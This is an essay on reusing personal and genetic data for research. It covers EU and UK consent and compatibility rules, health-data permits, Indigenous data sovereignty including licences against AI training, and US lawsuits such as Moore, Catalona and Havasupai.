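The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026) confirm that researchers can skip this test when they reuse data for research. A hospital can also skip it when it passes data to another institution for that institution's research. But if someone wants to use a research collection for a purpose other than research, the five factors generally apply. The Board, which brings together the national regulators, consulted on the draft until 25 June 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB guidelines on the use of personal data in scientific research* (2026). The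 draft does not cover national laws on health and genetic data, which may be stricter.

The exception covers uses that patients would hardly expect. For example, a study of depression counts as compatible even if it uses the history a patient gave her surgeon before a hip operation. But compatibility alone does not make the study lawful.

### Legal basis and consent to take part

Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis under Article 6. Article 9 bans the use of health and genetic data unless one of its exceptions applies, so medical researchers need one of those as well. Three legal bases matter most for research:

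| Legal basis | When researchers can use it | What a participant can do later |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | She has agreed freely, specifically and with information, and explicitly if the data concern health | Withdraw, after which they must stop, and delete or anonymise her data unless another basis justifies keeping them |
| Public interest | EU or national law gives the institution a research task | Object, though the institution can refuse if the work is necessary for that task |
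| Legitimate interests | Their interest in the research outweighs the effect on her (public authorities cannot use this basis for their own tasks) | Object, though they can refuse if their interest coincides with a public interest |

People who join a study usually sign a consent form because medical ethics or a law on clinical trials requires their agreement, to protect their dignity and bodily integrity. The GDPR does not require that consent, though the EDPB accepts it as an additional safeguard. A university may therefore need a volunteer's consent to enrol her and still process her data on the basis of public interest. UK Biobank likewise does not rely on its participants' consent as its legal basis for processing their data.

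A participant is most likely to notice the difference between consent to join a study and consent to data processing when she leaves. If her consent was the legal basis for using her data, the researchers lose their permission to use it. If they relied on public interest instead, the law may allow them to keep using the data they already have. Researchers can ask for both kinds of consent on one form, but the European Data Protection Board says they must keep the two requests clearly distinguishable.

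### Consent to "certain areas" of research

Consent must be specific to serve as a legal basis, which is difficult for a biobank. Recital 33, a paragraph in the GDPR's preamble, acknowledges that researchers often cannot fully identify their purposes when they collect data, and says that people should therefore be able to consent to "certain areas of scientific research", in keeping with recognised ethical standards. Recitals help courts interpret the articles but cannot override them, and Article 4 still defines consent as "specific".

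The Board reads the recital narrowly. Rothstein and colleagues quote an earlier statement in which the Board ruled out broad consent to the use of health data for unspecified future research of any kind. In its 2026 draft, the Board adds that a consent form must define the purposes as clearly as possible, so "scientific research" alone is not enough. A form may name a field, such as oncology, or an expected outcome, such as better treatments through genetic research. Blanket consent clearly fails this standard, and consent to "health-related research" with no further detail might fail too.

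The Board also expects biobanks to compensate for what donors cannot know in advance by publishing details of individual projects and letting donors subscribe to news. Biobanks should also consider an expiry date for consent and an independent oversight body, which might include a donor representative. Before each project, the biobank must check whether the project falls within the agreed area and whether donors would reasonably expect it, if possible after consulting groups that represent them. If the project fails this check, the biobank should ask donors for separate consent, which the Board calls dynamic consent.

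The check on expectations is the best part of the draft, because a project can fit the wording of a consent form and still surprise the people who signed it, as research by insurers did at UK Biobank. But the biobank does the check itself unless it has delegated it to an oversight body. The Board's examples are also broader than its principle suggests, since "better treatments" covers most of medical genetics.

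### The German form

German ethics committees used to disagree about whether biobanks could use broad consent. Some rejected it because they thought the Declaration of Helsinki or data protection law required information about a specific project. Strech, Bein and colleagues (2016), in *A template for broad consent in biobank research*, compared 30 German consent forms with a list of 41 items from ten sets of guidelines. The forms covered between 9 and 36 of the items. Only 9 forms mentioned future developments and changes, although these are the main reason biobanks need broad consent.

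A working group of the committees then wrote a common template, which all 53 committees accepted in November 2013. The template tells donors that researchers may use their material for purposes "which, at this stage, are unknown". It includes optional passages for biobanks that let donors choose which diseases their material may be used to study. It also warns that donors who learn of a health risk may have to declare it, for instance when applying for insurance. The group did not separately explain what happens after a donor dies, because it regarded that as part of the broad consent.

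The template predates the GDPR. In 2020 the Medical Informatics Initiative, a publicly funded network of German university hospitals, introduced a national form that the data protection authorities had accepted. The Board's draft describes a hospital network that works in much the same way, without naming a country:

1. When a patient comes for treatment, the hospital asks her to allow research in a broad range of named medical disciplines.
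2. For five years, the hospital adds records of her treatment to the collection unless she withdraws.
3. An independent ethics committee must approve each project before researchers can use the data.
4. The network publishes every project on a website and writes to patients who subscribe to its newsletter.
5. After five years the hospital stops adding records, though researchers can use the existing ones for longer (up to thirty years under the German form).
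6. If she returns for treatment, the hospital asks for another five years. If the network wants to add a discipline, it asks her about that separately.

The renewal rule is well designed because it takes the hospital almost no effort. The hospital doesn't have to trace anyone, and a patient who never comes back produces no new records there, so the collection loses none. Rothstein and colleagues want a similar limit in the United States and knew of no European country whose law explicitly imposes one, so the German limit comes from the form. The named disciplines are less helpful. If the list includes most of medicine, a patient learns little more from it than from the words "medical research", and she has to rely on the expiry date, the committee and the newsletter.

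### A cancer collection and a company's AI model

Suppose a hospital holds scans, tumour analyses and records from 5,000 people who consented to "cancer research by the hospital and its university partners". A company wants to use this data to train an AI model that finds tumours in scans, and then sell the model. The hospital has to work out whether the training counts as scientific research, because the presumption of compatibility depends on that.

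The Board's draft gives six factors for deciding whether research is scientific. Researchers should work methodically, follow ethical standards, make their results verifiable and work independently. They should also aim to add to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and their project should have the potential to advance knowledge or apply it in a new way. Research that meets all six counts as scientific. An organisation that misses some can still argue that its research qualifies, but each missing factor weakens its argument. Commercial motives do not disqualify a project. In one of the Board's examples, a start-up and a university study bias in generative AI, submit to ethical review and publish a peer-reviewed paper. Their project qualifies even though the start-up may use the results commercially.

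If the company trains its model in a similar joint study, the hospital does not need to apply the compatibility test. It still needs a legal basis, and the original consent covers only the hospital and its university partners. The hospital could ask the patients again or look for another basis, such as a national research law, along with an exception under Article 9. The Board warns that an organisation that relied on consent often cannot use the same legal basis for further research. Using a lawful alternative to get around a promise about who would receive the data would still be a poor way to treat patients.

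The company might instead train the model privately and keep its methods secret. This would probably not count as scientific research, even if the product helped patients, so the hospital would have to consider the five factors:

| Factor | In favour of reuse | Against reuse |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Both concern cancer | One is research and the other is developing a product for sale |
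| Context | Patients expected others to learn from their records | They trusted the hospital, and the form mentioned no company |
| Nature of the data | Scans can be separated from names | All the data concern health, and the tumour analyses may include genetic data |
| Consequences | The company would make no decisions about these patients | Records could leak, or the model could reproduce parts of them |
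| Safeguards | The hospital could code the data and keep the training on its own servers | It could not easily control a model that the company had taken away |

I think the reuse fails the compatibility test, mainly because of the context. Good security can reduce the risk of a leak, but patients would not expect their data to be used for a commercial product. A hospital that disagreed would still need an Article 9 exception, which for private product development usually means explicit consent. It should therefore ask the patients, and it must not make their treatment depend on the answer. The GDPR does not protect the data of patients who have died, though rules on medical confidentiality may.

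### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments proposed in November 2025, could change the answer for the hospital. One amendment would define scientific research. The proposed definition, quoted in Wyber's *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (2026), includes "technological development and demonstration" and allows a commercial aim. It refers to ethical standards and to a contribution to general knowledge and wellbeing, but not to independence or verifiable results. The company's private training might therefore qualify more easily than under the Board's six factors. Another amendment would state directly that further research is compatible with the original purpose. Bird & Bird's *The data omnibus* notes that the current text uses a double negative ("not … incompatible").

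The two members of the European Parliament in charge of the file left the Commission's definition largely unchanged in their joint draft of June 2026, but have since proposed opposing versions. Aura Salla's version follows the OECD's definition of research and development. Marina Kaljurand's covers only autonomous research in the public interest and drops the sentence about commercial aims. Some amendments from other members would confirm that training an AI system can count as research, while others would exclude it. Wyber, who writes on behalf of researchers, universities and libraries, argues that a clear definition is better than leaving courts to settle each case.

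An early draft in the Council of the EU, where member states negotiate, left the definition out. In *The Digital Omnibus*, the digital rights group EDRi welcomed that omission. The Council's presidency later proposed a new definition based on the Board's guidelines, which requires independence, public benefit and verifiable results. A secret training run would have trouble meeting these requirements. According to the draft in the Council's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), the Council also concluded that a planned European consent form for donating data for the common good, known as data altruism, was unnecessary, partly because of the Board's work on research.

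Member states agreed their position on 21 October, announced in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times reports in *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* that the position includes a principles-based definition and targeted exemptions for research. Negotiations cannot start until Parliament adopts its own position, which it had not done by 24 November, according to *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a news summary by the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. On 27 November, Science Europe, an association of research funders and research organisations, asked legislators in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* to define research by its methods rather than its expected applications.

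The Council's text on AI is more controversial. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports the view of noyb, an Austrian privacy group, that companies training AI would gain a presumed legitimate interest and would no longer need consent. That would help the company in the hospital example with its legal basis under Article 6. It would help less under Article 9, because the Commission designed its new exception for AI mainly to cover sensitive data that remain in a training set despite efforts to keep them out, and the company would be including cancer records deliberately.

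noyb also argues that the Council's wording on coded data would take many identifiers outside the GDPR, while the Council says that the definition of personal data stays the same. If noyb is right, the hospital would still have to follow the GDPR, but the company might not have to once it had received coded records without the key.

### The UK's version of consent to an area

The UK kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU and has since amended it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 moves the idea in Recital 33 into the binding text. Consent to an area of scientific research is valid if:

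- researchers cannot fully identify the purposes when they ask for it;
- asking in this way is consistent with generally recognised ethical standards for that area;
- people have the chance to consent to only part of the research, as far as its purposes allow.

The Act also defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", whether commercial or not. This definition is wider than the Board's, and a UK biobank has more certainty than an EU one. But the Act does not state how large an "area" of research may be, so people can still dispute whether "health-related research" qualifies as one. Nor would the Act let a company rely on the hospital's form, because patients who allowed cancer research by universities agreed to a limited group of users as well as an area of research.

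UK researchers can avoid these questions if their data no longer identify anyone. Stephenson Harwood's *Data and Cyber Update* (2026) describes draft guidance on this that the Information Commissioner's Office put out for consultation from August to October 2026. The same dataset can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another that holds more information. The regulator advises particular care with genetic data.

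### Permits in place of consent

For health records, the EU has already adopted a system that does not depend on consent. The European Health Data Space Regulation of 2025 covers electronic health data held by hospitals, registries, biobanks and others. Most of its rules on research access apply from March 2029, and those for genetic data from March 2031. They work as follows:

1. An applicant asks a health data access body, a public authority in each member state, for the data it needs and explains why.
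2. The body checks the purpose. The regulation allows research, statistics and the training of algorithms, including by companies. It bans uses such as advertising and decisions that raise someone's insurance premiums.
3. If the body approves, it issues a permit for as long as the work requires, up to ten years. The applicant can request an extension of up to ten more.
4. The holders supply the data, leaving out people who have opted out.
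5. The applicant works in a secure environment with anonymised data. If it can show that these will not do, it may receive coded data, but never the key.

Under Article 71, the patient can opt out of secondary use without giving reasons, and can change her mind later. A member state may still let public bodies use her data for certain important purposes, and opting out does not affect permits already issued. If she opts out a month after a project receives its permit, the project can keep using her data for almost ten years, and perhaps for another ten if the permit is extended.

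Under this system, the company in the hospital example could apply for a permit to train its model, and the hospital would have to supply the data. The company would have to show the access body that its purpose was allowed, but nobody would have to ask the 5,000 patients. The company would still need a legal basis for using coded data. The Board's draft accepts legitimate interests as that basis for scientific research with health data, because the regulation provides the exception under Article 9.

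Defenders of permits can point out that unanswered requests for consent would skew research on old hospital records, as they would in a biobank. A public body that sees every application can also refuse bad projects, whereas a patient decides only about her own data. The permit system also lets researchers take away only results that contain no personal data, a protection that UK Biobank lacked for years.

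Critics reply that silence is not agreement, and that many patients will never hear of the right to opt out. Whether this matters depends on how often each system would go against patients' wishes. Suppose that 90,000 of a region's 100,000 patients would agree to the use of their records in research and 10,000 would not. If the hospitals ask everyone for consent and 40% of each group reply, researchers get 36,000 records and miss 54,000 from people who would have agreed. If the hospitals rely on an opt-out and one in five of the unwilling patients uses it, researchers get 98,000 records, including 8,000 from people who would have refused.

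People who see consent mainly as protection from harm will probably accept the 8,000 if the secure environment works, while those who see it as control will not. The opt-out may also force a patient with a moral objection only to embryo research or commercial AI to withdraw from cancer research as well, unless her country offers more specific choices.

Rothstein and colleagues welcome the time limit on permits but call it "not ironclad", because access bodies can extend permits and the limit does not cover records outside the regulation, such as paper files. They also think researchers should keep participants informed and let them opt out of future disclosures even where the law does not require it.

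I find permits easier to defend for ordinary hospital records than for biobanks. A patient who had her appendix removed made no agreement about research, so a permit does not contradict anything she was told. A donor who signed a form limited to cancer research at universities was promised that limit, and a permit that lets a company use her data for something else would break the promise. The regulation allows member states to adopt stricter rules for genetic and biobank data, which they could use to make access bodies respect the limits in donors' consent forms.

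## Community consent and Indigenous data sovereignty

A hospital can keep every promise on its consent form and still harm people who never signed it. Suppose 200 members of a tribe of 2,000 give blood for a study after a nurse has fully explained it to each of them. The researchers find that 30% of the participants carry a gene variant linked to alcohol dependence, compared with 10% of the general population, and name the tribe in their article. An employer who reads the article may suspect any member of the tribe of carrying the variant, including the 1,800 who never enrolled.

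Ethicists call this group harm. A participant who regrets joining cannot undo the harm by withdrawing, because the figure would hardly change with 199 people. Group harm also reaches further than the exposure of relatives under open consent, since it affects members who have no close relative in the study. A study of migration can do similar damage if it contradicts a people's own account of where they come from or gives an opponent something to cite against a land claim. Specific consent doesn't help, because each donor can waive only her own rights, not her neighbours'.

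Harm to a group does not by itself show that the group must consent. Research on smoking has raised smokers' insurance premiums, yet few people think scientists needed smokers' collective permission. A tribe is different partly because it has a government that already makes binding decisions for its members, and partly because outsiders have often taken knowledge from Indigenous peoples without asking. The case for a tribal veto therefore rests on self-government as much as on harm, which makes it harder to extend to groups without a government.

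### Consultation, consent and sovereignty

In community consultation, researchers ask a group's members or leaders what they think of a study. They may change their plans in response or go ahead despite objections. Under community consent, a body that represents the group can refuse the study, which then does not take place there. Researchers normally need each participant's consent as well. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of an Indigenous people to govern data about its members, lands and knowledge, including data that a government or company already holds. *Mana Raraunga Data Sovereignty*, from New Zealand's national academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi, treats this right as inherent and as part of self-determination.

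Suppose the biobank of 2006 had enrolled many members of one tribe, and the dementia team of 2026 wanted to compare them with other donors. Consultation would entitle the tribe to a meeting. Community consent would let its council vote on the study. If the tribe had sovereignty over the data, it might keep the records on its own server, and the team would have to apply to the tribe for this study and every later one.

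The working instruments give groups very different amounts of power:

| Instrument | Who decides | About what | If an unforeseen use appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tribal research review board (US) | A board that the tribe appoints | Research within the tribe's jurisdiction | Researchers return to the board |
| Navajo moratorium | The Navajo Nation's government | Human genetic research within its jurisdiction | Not allowed while the moratorium lasts |
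| OCAP (Canada) | Each First Nation, or a body it authorises | Data about First Nations, whoever holds them | The nation agrees to new terms or refuses |
| CARE principles | Whoever holds the data, who should defer to the people concerned | Indigenous data in any collection | The holder checks the recorded limits and asks |
| San Code of Research Ethics | The South African San Council | Research with San communities | The new study goes to the Council |
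| Māori data governance | Government agencies, which Māori bodies press to share control | Mainly data that the state holds on Māori | No binding general rule |
| Te Hiku Media's licence | Te Hiku Media, as guardian | Its Māori recordings and speech tools | Te Hiku judges the request by Māori custom |

### The Navajo Nation

The Navajo Nation, in the south-western United States, set up its Human Research Review Board in 1996. According to Diné College's *Voices of the Diné Summit Spotlights Genetic Research and Indigenous Health* (2025), researchers must leave ownership of the data with the tribe, obtain each participant's consent and report their findings to the community. The board's *Meeting Agenda* (2026) lists quarterly reports, serious adverse events and manuscripts among its continuing work. A researcher who found a new use for old data would therefore need the board's approval before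 publishing. Researchers must also accept Navajo civil jurisdiction over their research and publications, according to *Indigenous Peoples' human genomic sovereignty*.

In April 2002 the Nation went further and stopped genetic research within its jurisdiction until it amended its research code. Begay, Garrison and colleagues list the concerns behind the moratorium, including misuse of DNA samples, lack of consultation and disregard for traditional knowledge. The Havasupai Tribe in Arizona later sued because researchers had used blood samples for purposes beyond the diabetes study that tribal members thought they had joined.

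The Navajo moratorium on genetic research was meant to last until the Nation had a policy. After 15 years, Navajo Times' *Tribe may be ready to allow genetic research* reported near consensus in favour of allowing it among the leaders, researchers and medicine men at a workshop. A committee set up a working group in 2018 to write the rules. In 2024 the Nation re-established the working group and adopted a policy statement claiming control over when and how anyone shares genetic data on Navajo people, plants, animals and ecosystems.

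The Navajo Nation Council's *Proposed Agenda of the Genetics Policy Development Working Group* (2026), for a meeting in March, lists "initial work plans" and a review of the policy documents written so far. It gives no names for the seats reserved for a medicine person and three community representatives. *Navajo data sovereignty has its roots in a native seed bank*, a news report from August 2026, describes the group's continuing work but does not mention an end to the moratorium, so it appears to be still in force after 24 years.

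### OCAP, CARE and the San Code

OCAP stands for ownership, control, access and possession. First Nations in Canada developed the principles in the late 1990s while running their own health survey, and the First Nations Information Governance Centre now promotes them. Under OCAP, a First Nation owns information about its community collectively, controls how researchers collect and use it, and can see it wherever it is held. Possession means physically holding the data, because a nation that relies on a university's promise has little recourse if the university breaks it. In practice, the nation and the researchers sign an agreement on who stores the data and what the researchers may study, and any other use needs a new agreement. OCAP is not a statute, so a nation's power over data that others already hold depends mostly on such contracts.

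The CARE principles, which Indigenous scholars set out in a 2020 article, are collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. They complement the FAIR principles, under which scientists make data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. A community may fear the very reuse that FAIR is meant to make easier. Under CARE, data holders consider future harm and attach a record of the data's origin and any limits on reuse. Kukutai, a Māori scholar at the University of Waikato, describes one way to attach such a record in *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (2024). Communities add digital labels to genetic data, stating for example that consent conditions exist or that the community is open to commercial proposals. Three tribes have labelled a national biodiversity database this way. Researchers can use the labels to find out whom to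 ask, but the labels cannot stop anyone who ignores them.

In 2010 a team published the genomes of four San men. Sallah, Tarmoun and colleagues (2026), in *Biobanking across Africa*, report that communities objected to the verbal consent, to pejorative descriptions and to cultural details irrelevant to the findings. This gave the San a reason to write their own rules, and in 2017 San groups in South Africa published a code based on respect, honesty, justice and fairness, care, and due process. Under the code, the San Council takes part in a study from design to publication. The code binds researchers only if their university, funder or ethics committee enforces it. A South African council also would not obviously have been the right body to ask about the four men, because they lived in Namibia.

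### Māori data and a licence against AI training

New Zealand's founding treaty, signed in 1840, upholds Māori authority over their treasures (*taonga*), and many Māori now count data among them. The state holds most of this data. When the 2018 census missed nearly a third of Māori, the statistics office filled the gaps with data that people had given the government for other purposes. Kukutai cites the episode as evidence of the state's skill in linking data, but it is also a fair example of an unforeseen use about which nobody consulted Māori as a group.

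The tribes (*iwi*) work through a national leaders' forum, whose trust, Te Kāhui Raraunga, has built a platform that gives them access to government data. In October 2025 the trust added an AI framework to its Māori Data Governance Model, with monitoring for bias and a way to leave or change a harmful system. RNZ's *Iwi leaders unveil AI safeguards to protect Māori data* (2025) quotes the trust's lead technician, Kirikowhai Mikaere, saying that people had provided data without giving permission for its use in AI. The trust could only urge agencies to adopt the framework. New Zealand has no Māori data sovereignty law, and Kukutai notes that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy.

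Te Hiku Media has more control because it holds its own data. The organisation belongs to five tribes of the far north and began as a radio station in 1990. It recorded elders to keep the language alive, and when transcribing the archive by hand proved too slow, it decided to teach computers to transcribe Māori. According to The Spinoff, a 2018 campaign collected hundreds of hours of new speech within ten days. In *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora*, its own account, Te Hiku Media describes itself as guardian of the recordings and says that it will not release Māori data openly. Most Māori lack the money and equipment to profit from open data, so others would benefit instead.

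Its licence works as follows:

1. Anyone who wants to use the speech tools must sign a legally binding agreement.
2. The user may not use them for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building Māori language collections.
3. Te Hiku decides other requests according to Māori custom (*tikanga*).
4. Data that a user submits remain in that user's guardianship, and benefits from Te Hiku's own data go back to their source.

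The second rule is aimed at AI training. Without it, a company could transcribe Māori broadcasts with the tool and train a competing model on the output. But the rule also seems to apply to a Māori family that transcribes its grandmother's recordings and wants to build a model of her dialect. The family would remain guardian of the recordings but would need Te Hiku's agreement to build the model.

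Te Hiku's own AI tools were also an unforeseen use, since an elder who spoke on the radio in the 1990s can hardly have agreed to machine learning. Elders and native speakers endorsed a move into digital media at a meeting in 2013, but that is not the same as approving a speech model. A similar problem arose when the public broadcaster RNZ opened its archive to Te Hiku. RNZ's *Media collaboration to develop Māori language tools* (2024) lists conditions including no financial gain and no reuse beyond what the parties agreed. According to the Māori text of the release, the archive's keepers talked to the tribes after RNZ and Te Hiku had signed an agreement in December 2023. That sounds more like consultation than consent, but it gave somebody a chance to speak for people who had died, which a dynamic consent platform cannot do.

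The licence does not bind anyone who never signed it, so it protects recordings only while their guardian keeps them off the open web. Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, including 1,381 hours of Māori. Willison, in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation*, quotes Te Hiku's staff asking who gave OpenAI the right to build on such recordings.

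### What happened in African biobanks

Community consent might help where individual consent works badly. Sallah and colleagues describe a health screening programme with a biobank in KwaZulu-Natal, South Africa, where some participants who said they understood the study recalled nothing about the biobank. Several thought they had enrolled for a free check-up. They also cite a 2025 review of genomic studies across sub-Saharan Africa, which found that local norms about who makes decisions affected how well people understood consent. People may learn more from a meeting led by trusted neighbours than from a form.

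But an agreement with a community depends on institutions that can honour it. In 2019 a dispute involving the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genomics centre, revealed confusion over who owned African samples and who could commercialise them. The genomics company 54gene collapsed in 2023, and litigation followed over control of its collection. Villagers who had trusted a nurse or an elder would have had no say in what a company's creditors did. Some countries also have incomplete rules on exporting samples. *Precision oncology without borders* notes that ethics review is still designed mainly for single projects, so a later use may have no obvious reviewer.

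Sallah and colleagues conclude that mistrust is often a rational response to this record. They want the community to be a party to the contract that transfers its samples, with benefits fixed before collection, and they want a national regulator to license biobanks and publish every approved transfer. They base their argument on earlier studies and do not test the proposal. They do point out that consultation gives communities no right that survives the end of a grant or the sale of a company.

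### Who speaks for the group

A community cannot give consent as an individual does, so some person or body has to consent for it and may get its wishes wrong, as the Yoruba elders in Ogunrin's study did. Māori thinkers disagree even about how to frame the debate. Taiuru (2021), in *Kaitiakitanga Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, argues that discussions of Māori data sovereignty have ignored traditional Māori models of property in favour of Eurocentric ones, and proposes six licences.

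Defenders of community consent can reply that donors do not elect ethics or access committees either, whereas a tribal council answers to voters and its review board answers to the council. This is a good reply for the Navajo Nation but a weaker one for a village where researchers went to the chief as the easiest person to reach. Where no accountable body exists, researchers would do better to consult several parts of the community, including young people, and to describe this as consultation rather than consent.

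If a group agrees to research and one member doesn't, her refusal should stand, as it does under the Navajo board's requirement of individual consent. If she wants to join and the group refuses, she loses an opportunity. Manson's distinction between permitting and commanding weakens her complaint, because a right to give blood is not a right to have someone run a study. But a moratorium also stops researchers who would include her. A government may restrict its citizens' choices to protect others, and a temporary ban while it writes rules is easy to defend. A ban that lasts for decades is harder to defend, particularly when a patient has a rare disease that nobody can study in her own community.

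### Where the group ends

The Navajo moratorium applies on the Nation's territory, but many Navajo people live elsewhere. An analysis of the 2010 census counted about 150,000 people on the Nation, 33,000 in nearby border towns and 86,000 in metropolitan areas. *A workshop considering genetic research and data collection* (Spicer, 2026) describes a three-day meeting of 36 people on this gap. It is unclear who should approve research on Native people outside tribal lands. Participants still saw reason for tribes to review it, mainly solidarity. Tribes that the US government does not recognise are in an even weaker position.

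Māori groups face the same difficulty, since 84% of the members of Te Hiku's five tribes live outside the far north. Some people also belong to more than one group. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic voice modelled on a speaker, Katipa, who has ties to three tribes. The researcher, Keegan, did not release the voice publicly and is discussing guardianship with all three tribes, but they might one day disagree about its use.

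Limiting a tribe's authority over research to its territory leaves out members who have moved away, while extending it to all members gives the council power over people who may have left to escape it. A better test for research off tribal land may be whether the study reports results about the tribe. If it does, the tribe has a stake wherever the donors live. A Navajo woman in Phoenix who joins a general cancer study exposes her people to much less risk, provided nobody later sorts the data by ancestry. The biobank could forbid such sorting in its access contracts unless the tribe agrees.

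### What research loses

Group control can seriously disadvantage the group itself. Indigenous people make up less than 0.05% of participants in genetic studies, according to *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, a survey of Navajo community members. KNAU (2021), an Arizona public radio station, interviewed a scientist who studies how genes affect which medicine and dose a patient needs. She works with other tribes but could not work with the Navajo Nation because of the moratorium. If a variant common among Navajo patients makes a standard dose dangerous, doctors may take longer to find out.

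Begay and colleagues point out that some genetic studies offer medical benefits without a clear way for underrepresented people to receive them. This weakens the objection about lost benefits but does not remove it, since a dosing study could help Navajo patients directly. Community control also does not always mean refusal. RNZ opened its archive for AI development for the first time when it gave Te Hiku access, partly because of Te Hiku's position on data sovereignty. By its own assessment, Te Hiku's Māori speech recognition is 92% accurate and outperforms that of the large technology companies. It is not yet known whether the Navajo Nation's rules would work as well, because a general ban has been in place instead since 2002.

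## Lawsuits over research beyond what donors agreed to

A tribe with its own review board can refuse a study before it starts. Other donors usually learn about an unwelcome use years afterwards, and if the institution won't help them, they may sue. The best-known suits are American and rest on four kinds of claim:

| Claim | What the donor has to show | Why it may not cover a use that nobody foresaw |
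|---|---|---|
| Lack of informed consent, or breach of a duty of loyalty | Someone who owed her the facts kept back something that mattered to her decision | Nobody can conceal a plan that does not exist yet |
| Conversion (misusing another person's property) | The tissue was still hers | Courts tend to treat donated tissue as a gift |
| Unjust enrichment | The defendant knowingly kept a benefit she provided, and it would be unfair to keep it without paying | It concerns the profit, not the use |
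| A constitutional or statutory right | The use infringed that particular right | The right may be too narrow, for instance if it covers only medical care |

### Undisclosed research and ownership of tissue

In 1976, John Moore went to the University of California's hospital in Los Angeles with a rare leukaemia. His doctor, David Golde, recommended removing his spleen, and Moore signed a consent form for the operation. Moore later alleged that Golde had already arranged to take pieces of the spleen for research. For seven years Golde had him travel from Seattle to give blood, bone marrow, skin and sperm, telling him his health required it. Meanwhile, Golde grew Moore's white blood cells into a cell line, a population that keeps dividing in the laboratory. The university patented it, and Golde acquired rights to 75,000 shares in a company that paid for exclusive access. When Moore asked whether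 his samples had any commercial value, Golde and his colleagues allegedly said they did not.

In *Moore v. Regents of University of California* (1990), the Supreme Court of California had to decide only whether these allegations, if true, gave Moore a case. It let him sue over the secrecy, because a doctor who seeks consent to a procedure must disclose any research or financial interest that might affect his medical judgment. But it rejected the conversion claim, because no reported case supported it and a state law on disposing of tissue left patients with few of an owner's rights. The court also regarded the patented cell line as the inventors' product, distinct from the cells taken from Moore's body. Conversion makes everyone who receives the goods liable, even people who knew nothing of the original wrong. The court worried that other scientists would therefore risk a lawsuit with every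 sample they received, which it called a "litigation lottery".

The duty the court recognised would not help the woman who gave blood in 2006, because her nurse had no dementia study to disclose. The judges said that a doctor with no research plans when he recommends an operation has not harmed the patient's medical interests. They also noted that the threat of property claims might lead doctors to obtain consent "in the broadest possible terms" to any conceivable research. Stronger property rights could therefore have led to broader consent forms without making patients better informed.

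The parents who sued Miami Children's Hospital had contributed much more to the research than Moore had. In 1987 one of them asked a research doctor, Reuben Matalon, to look for the gene behind Canavan disease, a fatal inherited disorder. The parents and several charities found other families, compiled a registry, and supplied blood, urine, autopsy tissue and money. Matalon's team isolated the gene in 1993. The parents had expected affordable tests and results that anyone could use, but they seem to have had no written agreement guaranteeing either. Matalon had meanwhile joined the hospital, which obtained a patent on the gene in 1997, began charging royalties and warned testing centres that it might enforce the patent.

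In *Greenberg vs. Miami Children's Hospital Research Institute, Inc* (2003), a federal judge in the Southern District of Florida dismissed every claim except unjust enrichment. Matalon, the researcher, had not treated the families, so he did not owe them the disclosure that Golde owed Moore as his doctor. The judge accepted that, under Florida law, using property for a purpose other than the one it was given for is conversion. That rule would cover Manson's example of the borrowed car, but the judge held that a donor's property right in tissue ends when she gives it away. He added that the hospital had used the samples only for medical research and had commercialised the results.

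The unjust enrichment claim survived because the families had invested time and money in a joint project, which made them more than donors. Someone who only gives blood to a biobank could hardly say the same. The parties settled later in 2003. The hospital kept its paid licences for testing, and scientists looking for a cure could use the gene for free.

The third case was a dispute over a collection of prostate tissue, blood and DNA that the surgeon William Catalona had helped build at Washington University in St Louis. When he moved to Northwestern University in 2003, he wrote to tens of thousands of people, and about 6,000 participants signed a form asking Washington University to release their samples to him. The university sued to establish that it owned the collection.

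In *Washington University v. Catalona* (2007), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the university. The court relied heavily on the documents participants had signed, which described the samples as a donation and "a free and generous gift" that other institutions might use, perhaps in studies 10 or 20 years later. A gift can carry conditions, but here the conditions only let participants stop taking part, prevent further use of their samples and, under the brochure and some of the forms, have them destroyed. Participants could not take the samples back or choose who received them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2008.

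The result fits Manson's distinction between permitting a use and commanding one. It may also have protected the collection, since the samples might have been dispersed if they had followed individual doctors. According to St. Louis Public Radio (2006), the trial judge had feared that they would become "nothing more than chattel going to the highest bidder".

But the appeal judges did not closely examine what the participants had understood. Because the dispute was over ownership, they accepted that the participants had made an "informed decision" to donate, and asked what rights such donors keep. In a footnote, they declined to decide whether a line in the forms waiving any claim to the tissue was valid.

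### The Havasupai Tribe and Arizona State University

The Havasupai, who live at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, had an unusually high rate of diabetes, and around 1990 researchers from Arizona State University offered to look for a genetic cause. One of them, the geneticist Therese Markow, was also interested in schizophrenia. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals in *Havasupai Tribe of the Havasupai Reservation v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008), an anthropologist on the project told her that the tribe would probably not want a study of anything else, though he did not rule it out. Almost immediately, she applied for a grant to study schizophrenia among tribal members and received it.

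Between 1990 and 1992 the researchers took blood from more than 200 people. They met the Tribal Council several times but allegedly never mentioned any research except on diabetes, according to Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009). But the written consent form covered research into the causes of behavioural and medical disorders. Many members of the tribe did not speak English, so the conversations probably mattered more to them than the form.

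The work ruled out a genetic explanation for the diabetes. Scientists also used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and shared it with other institutions. The migration research contradicted the tribe's teaching that its people originated in the Grand Canyon. According to The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon*, the tribe's claim to be the canyon's guardians is based on that teaching.

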